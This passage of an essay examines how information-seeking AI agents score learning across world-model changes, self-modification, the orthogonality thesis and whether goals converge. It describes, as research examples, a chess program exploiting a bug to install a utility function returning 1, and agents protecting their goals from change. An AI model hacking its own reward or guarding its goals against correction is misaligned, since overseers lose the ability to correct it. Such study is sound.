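Scoring by the later model rewards the robot for forgetting and unlearning. The entropy of the prior limits how much a knowledge-seeker can expect to learn, but a robot that may rewrite its prior at any time has no such limit. Scoring by the later model can also make noise valuable. An information-seeker in front of the television with eight random patterns could adopt a model in which each pattern is a hidden fact about the world and score 3 bits a step, and no percept would count against the switch.

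The same rule penalises an agent for finding a better theory. If the robot realises that the label on the drawer identifies which of the sixteen keys is inside, opening the drawer will teach it 4 bits less. The information-gain formula can't offset this loss by rewarding the discovery if the old and new theories have no common set of hypotheses. Compression progress does reward the discovery, but it also gives more reward to an agent that starts with a poor compressor.

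Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) provide formal support for scoring by the earlier model in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their framework, each action has a part that affects the world and a part that chooses the policy or utility function the agent will use next. They describe a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to install a utility function that always returns 1. They show that the ability to self-modify is harmless to the original goal if and only if the agent foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges the future with its present utility function. Such an agent wouldn't use the bug, and all its optimal policies leave it essentially unmodified in practice. Hibbard had proved only that at least one optimal policy does.

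Their examples of utility functions include a knowledge-seeking one, $u = 1 - \rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the probability the agent's beliefs give to its history $h$. They assume that modifications don't affect $\rho$, and describe this as mainly a technical assumption. It matters more for a knowledge-seeker than for a reward-seeker, because $\rho$ is part of the knowledge-seeker's goal. The theorem therefore covers an agent that always scores histories with the same $\rho$. Such an agent can still learn in the ordinary way, because $\rho$ already specifies a response to every possible history, but it can't change to a theory that $\rho$ leaves out. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) questions whether agents embedded in their environment have the same incentive to preserve their goals, but it keeps the assumption that modifications don't affect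 $\rho$.

Scoring by the earlier model also has a drawback. The robot in the table would reject the theory with sixteen keys even if it were true, because adopting it leads to a choice that scores worse under the old theory. If the robot opened the drawer anyway and found a third key, calculating with the old model would mean dividing zero by zero, as with the old model of the corridor.

A fixed outside model avoids both problems if it is broad enough. A knowledge-seeker's universal prior is such a model, and it covers all computable theories. But the outside model needs its own record of what the agent has seen. If that record contains only what the agent remembers, rereading the forgotten card will still earn 2 bits. The model must also assign probabilities to the readings of any sensor the agent might acquire.

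A designer can bring the outside model into the agent by adding another level of uncertainty. Biehl and colleagues measure a knowledge-seeker's gain on the parameters that define its environment, and remark that one could extend this to the hyperprior, which covers uncertainty about the prior. If the robot gives each theory of the drawer a probability of 50%, opening the drawer is worth 3.22 bits, of which 0.72 are about which theory is right, and the envelope is still worth 2. The robot opens the drawer and can move from one theory to the other by Bayes' rule, so there is no change of model to score. But the designer chose the 50%, and a robot that could edit it would again need a rule about whose probabilities to use.

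## Whether agents would converge on information goals because these survive

If designers don't fix in advance how an agent's goal should carry over to a new theory, the goal may change as the agent's models improve. Some writers expect such changes to push intelligent agents towards the same few goals. Information goals are obvious candidates because they stay defined in every model. The expectation that agents will converge conflicts with at least one version of the orthogonality thesis.

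### Weak and strong orthogonality

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. One of his examples is an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

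In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form, which holds that for any tractable goal some possible agent pursues it, from a strong form, which adds that the goal doesn't have to make the agent complicated, inefficient or defective. He imagines aliens who offer people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of paperclips, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses the same labels differently. Its weak thesis is that almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence in some environment, and its strong thesis is that this holds in every environment.

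Armstrong calls the opposite view *convergence*. It holds that every superintelligence people could design would have one of a small set of goals, smaller than the range of goals humans have now. Jessica Taylor, discussing the philosopher Nick Land, describes it as a tendency for final goals to converge to a point as intelligence increases.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes claims about which agents are possible from claims about which are likely. So one can accept Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and still predict that nearly all highly intelligent agents will seek information. But this prediction conflicts with Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, because it implies that agents with goals about objects have difficulty keeping those goals defined, while information-seekers don't.

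### The inference from surviving to convergence

The inference has five steps:

1. Agents that become more intelligent keep replacing their world models.
2. A replacement can leave an object-level goal undefined.
3. An agent drops or reinterprets a goal that is undefined.
4. Information goals stay defined through every replacement.
5. So, after enough replacements, agents have only information goals left.

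This argument is a reconstruction from several works, none of which contains all of it. Totschnig's *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) defends the first three steps, arguing that even a technical definition depends on scientific theories. The definition of the metre, for example, refers to light, vacuum and the second. If the theories behind a goal's definition fail, an agent has to reinterpret the goal or abandon it as meaningless, as we would if somebody asked us to preserve the aether.

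*Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) comes closest to the fourth step. It concludes that a goal is guaranteed to stay well defined as an AI becomes more intelligent only if programmers state it in physical quantities, such as particle arrangements, energy, entropy and causal entropy. The paper presents this as a problem because none of the resulting goals seems desirable. It doesn't predict that an AI would adopt them on its own.

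The guarantee that information goals survive is also doubtful. De Blanc's temperature goal referred to the motions of atoms, and the change of physics left it undefined. Totschnig adds that there is no unambiguous way to identify particles, positions and moments. The entropy of a gas depends on how a theory counts its states, and quantum theory changed how they are counted.

### Gillis: minds that do science must be open to drift

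Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, comes closest to predicting convergence. Gillis grants that the space of possible minds is enormous, but argues that a possible mind can still be unstable or extremely improbable. For instance, some utility functions don't map coherently onto the physics of our universe, and an agent with one would not accomplish its aims.

The main argument is based on people, who usually get through ontological crises without breaking down. Gillis suggests that they can do this because a human brain doesn't apply one fixed utility function. A person uses different parts of the same network, with different priorities, when fetching coffee in the morning and when walking around in the evening. People also simulate other people's perspectives and keep traces of them. All these partial selves react to a new theory, some cope better than others,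 and they later merge, leaving the person with slightly different values.

Gillis concludes that if this is the only way around an ontological crisis, any mind that can do science must be open to "value drift". Its values can then drift towards any *attractors* that exist, meaning values that minds tend to reach from many starting points. Gillis mentions two candidates. One is causal path entropy, which Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed and which roughly measures how many futures remain open to a system. The other is epistemic rationality, the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake, which might gradually overwrite an agent's other values. An AI with a fixed desire for paperclips would be too poor a scientist to model people correctly, so people could notice and destroy it.

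Gillis doesn't show that this is the only way around a crisis. An agent whose designers gave it a translation method, or whose goal depends only on a natural latent, could adopt a new theory and keep its goal. Drift doesn't require an attractor either, since a marble on a flat table moves when pushed but has no place where it must end up. Gillis leaves open whether universal attractors exist and what they would be. Causal path entropy also depends on the agent's world model. If an agent learns to distinguish ten versions of a future it used to count as one, the action leading there seems to keep more options open than before.

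### Taylor: values change but don't all meet

Taylor also argues from ontological change against strong orthogonality, but rejects convergence. More intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies, and utility functions are most naturally stated in terms of an ontology, so an agent's intelligence and its utility function are correlated. Paperclips, for example, seem most relevant to agents of roughly human intelligence and become a less natural category for much more intelligent ones. Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to carry old values over to a new ontology, and would drop this argument if somebody found one.

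Taylor rejects convergence because even ideal rationality leaves some things open, including the utility function and the prior probabilities of untestable claims. Taylor also cites *logical induction*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them through a market in which programs place bets. If a statement can be neither proved nor disproved, its probability can settle almost anywhere, but it still shifts along the way to fit the algorithm's other beliefs. Taylor expects values to behave similarly, changing as an agent thinks more but not becoming the same in all agents. Taylor calls this view *obliqueness* and guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees from complete convergence, but admits that it is unclear what this number measures.

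If priors stay open in this way, convergence on information goals would not guarantee that agents rank experiments the same way. Two robots could both maximise information gain and still disagree about whether to scratch a rock or heat it, because they have different priors about its varieties.

### What replaces an undefined goal

The third step of the inference is the weakest. As de Blanc notes, an agent has to resolve an ontological crisis before it can make plans towards its goals. Until then, its old utility function doesn't score anything in the new model, so the agent can't use it to favour an information goal over any other successor. Armstrong raises a similar point about convergence in general. If designers try to give agents one goal and fail, accidents and faulty implementation could just as well leave those agents with a much wider range of goals.

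Reinterpreting a goal stated in obsolete terms, such as preserving the aether, doesn't turn it into a goal of learning either. Totschnig describes two ways to read such a goal. The agent can read it as its authors understood it, which makes it unachievable, or as they would have understood it if they had known what the agent knows, which requires the agent to work out what they would have wanted.

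A defender of the inference can reply that an agent may have several goals, so that a crisis removes some and leaves others. Suppose an agent gives switching on a heater a score of 0.9 and leaving it off a score of 0.3, as in the first example of a room at 20 degrees, and adds 0.01 for every bit it expects to learn. It would leave the heater off only if it expected to learn over 60 bits more by doing so. If a new theory then leaves the temperature term undefined and the program skips undefined terms, the agent will seek only information, even though nobody chose a new goal for it. It will pick whichever option it expects to learn more from, however small the difference.

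Convergence could happen this way, but only if the designers included the bonus for information and the program skips the undefined term. In many programming languages, adding a number to an undefined value gives another undefined value, so the agent would still be stuck. A bonus for anything else that stays defined would take over in the same way.

### Digits of π and other survivors

Like information goals, reward signals and many mathematical goals stay defined when an agent's world model changes. Bostrom's example is an AI whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of π. The thousandth decimal is the same in classical and quantum physics, so a theory of matter can't make the goal meaningless. A new theory may still change how the agent ranks its actions, for instance by revealing a faster way to build computers.

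| Goal | Stays defined in a new model | Gives the same record the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | Yes | Yes |
| Correct digits of π printed by the agent | Yes | Yes |
| Surprise of the agent's percepts | Yes | No |
| Number of paperclips in the world | Only if the agent can translate "paperclip" | Depends on the translation |

If agents converged on goals because those goals survive changes in their world models, they would be more likely to converge on outputting digits of π than on a goal defined by surprise. The table counts only digits that the agent itself outputs. An agent that wants digits to exist anywhere in the world has to decide which physical objects count as stored digits, and that part of its goal may need translating when its world model changes.

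Mathematical goals can also fail if they refer to the agent. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. A consistent reasoning system cannot prove its own Gödel statement, so whenever the agent improves, its goal becomes a new statement that it still cannot prove.

One reason to expect agents to converge on information rather than π is that information is useful for almost everything. Bostrom expects most intelligent agents to value many kinds of information as a means to their ends. Gillis recalls an anarchist's warning that the strategies people adopt tend to become ends in themselves, so a wish to learn could replace the goal it first served.

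Yudkowsky answers a related argument, that an agent without pure curiosity would be at a disadvantage. If studying electromagnetism leads to more paperclips later, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip-maximiser knows this and studies it, so it need not fall behind agents that study electromagnetism for fun.

An agent of this kind seeks only information that could affect its decisions. Bostrom gives the standard measure of what information is worth, which is the expected result of the best decisions with it minus the expected result of the best decisions without it. A robot that sorts rocks into two equally likely minerals is right half the time if it guesses and 90% of the time after a scratch test, so the test is worth 0.4 correctly sorted rocks. Heating the rock to find out its variety yields 2 bits but is worth nothing to the robot, since the variety doesn't indicate the mineral. The measure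 requires a utility function, so if the sorting goal becomes undefined, the robot can no longer calculate what any information is worth and loses its reason to seek it.

This reply works for agents that calculate why they want information. A neural network may instead have learned a habit of exploring, which could continue after the original goal is gone. The agent would then be curious because curiosity was useful in training. The fact that information goals stay defined would explain only why the habit can persist.

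### Why an agent would translate its goal

An agent that expects to change its world model has a reason to protect its goal beforehand. Like the self-modifying agents that Everitt and colleagues studied, it will in practice keep its goal if it foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current goal. Bostrom notes that such an agent might still rewrite its goal when it changes its ontology, to express the old goal in the new terms.

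Suppose the temperature agent realises that its theory of atoms may fail, and can choose now what its successor will do in that case. Under one rule, the successor pursues whatever the new theory identifies as the cause of a reading of 20 degrees. Under another, it seeks information. The agent expects the first successor to run the heater, which scores 0.9, and the second to run it about half the time, which scores 0.6, so it chooses the first rule. That rule may translate the goal imperfectly, but the agent will still prefer it if it looks better than giving up the goal.

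The agent could also keep its goal in a part of itself whose world model never changes. Armstrong imagines an *oracle*, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If people attached it to an ordinary human-level agent, the combination would be a superintelligence with the ordinary agent's goal. The oracle could revise its physics any number of times, provided that it could still answer questions about paperclips. To do so, it would have to translate the goal into its new physics, so the arrangement would fail for a goal such as preserving the aether.

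Totschnig also objects to the idea that an agent will guard its goal. He thinks a general intelligence would understand that a goal needs a justification, and would adopt only goals that followed from values it recognised. He argues that we should expect the agent to change its original goal whether values come from the objective world, the agent's own reason, its evolution or its subjective will. The Ethics Blog (2022) replies that Totschnig is using AI "as a projection screen for human self-images". Yudkowsky would answer that a paperclip-maximiser considers only how many paperclips each action will produce, never whether paperclips are justified. Even if Totschnig is right, none of these four accounts of value favours information goals over others.

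*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also denies that intelligence and values are separate, on the grounds that they evolved together in living things and both serve a drive towards survival and growth. If that extends to machines, the common goal would be survival. Bostrom, however, expects an intelligent alien to care about things like food and injury because it evolved, but says an artificial mind need not care about any of them.

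### Limited memory and computing power

The case for some convergence is stronger for agents with limited resources. Bostrom notes that an agent can gain by deleting part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of storage and is unlikely ever to matter. Similarly, an agent that has to translate a long list of concerns after every change of theory might keep only those that are easy to carry over.

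Simplicity may favour information goals, but a pressure towards simplicity alone would lead agents to indifference. Taylor points out that values take less to describe when they reuse parts of an agent's mental machinery. An agent that already calculates probabilities needs only a few more lines of code to calculate information gain. It needs even less code to add up a reward signal, and less still to treat all outcomes as equal.

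Yudkowsky reports, cautioning that he may be misquoting, that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to a related view, though it isn't his main hypothesis. On this view, only some goals can stay stable in a powerful AI with limited resources that thinks about and modifies itself. One possible reason is that a system retraining its own parts can adequately supervise only goals that are direct functions of its sense data. It can easily check whether a retrained part still responds correctly to a sensor reading, but it has to identify diamonds before it can check whether the part still pursues them.

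This argument favours reward signals over most information goals. Surprise and information gain depend on the agent's model as well as its sense data, so a supervisor would have to know which model to use. The length of the agent's record under a fixed compressor is an exception, because anyone can calculate it from the record alone. If the possibility Christiano raises is real, agents might drift towards goals about their own inputs, and information goals would be a minority of those.

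### What trained systems could show

Experiments could test several of these steps. Researchers could train agents to keep a simulated room at a set temperature, with no reward for curiosity. They would then replace the agents' sensors, let the agents learn to predict the new readings without any reward, and see whether each one runs the heater, triggers its old reward signal or looks at facts unrelated to temperature. Agents would have to give something up to look, and the facts would have to be useless for the original task, because otherwise an agent that still wanted a warm room might also look at them. If the convergence argument is right, more capable agents would choose the useless facts more often. If they ran the heater instead, they would have translated their goal.

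Experiments with curiosity rewards don't settle whether agents would converge on information goals. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) reports that agents rewarded for curiosity learn to navigate unfamiliar game levels faster than agents trained only to win. Keller and colleagues (2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards and found that some produce more useful world models. Designers chose the reward in both cases, so the results are evidence that it is useful to give an agent an information goal, not that an agent with another goal would acquire one.

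Testing Gillis's claim requires a different experiment. Researchers could train two groups of agents to revise their world models, giving one group a fixed goal and a translator and the other goals that can drift. If the first group adopted new theories as readily as the second, a mind could do science without being open to value drift.
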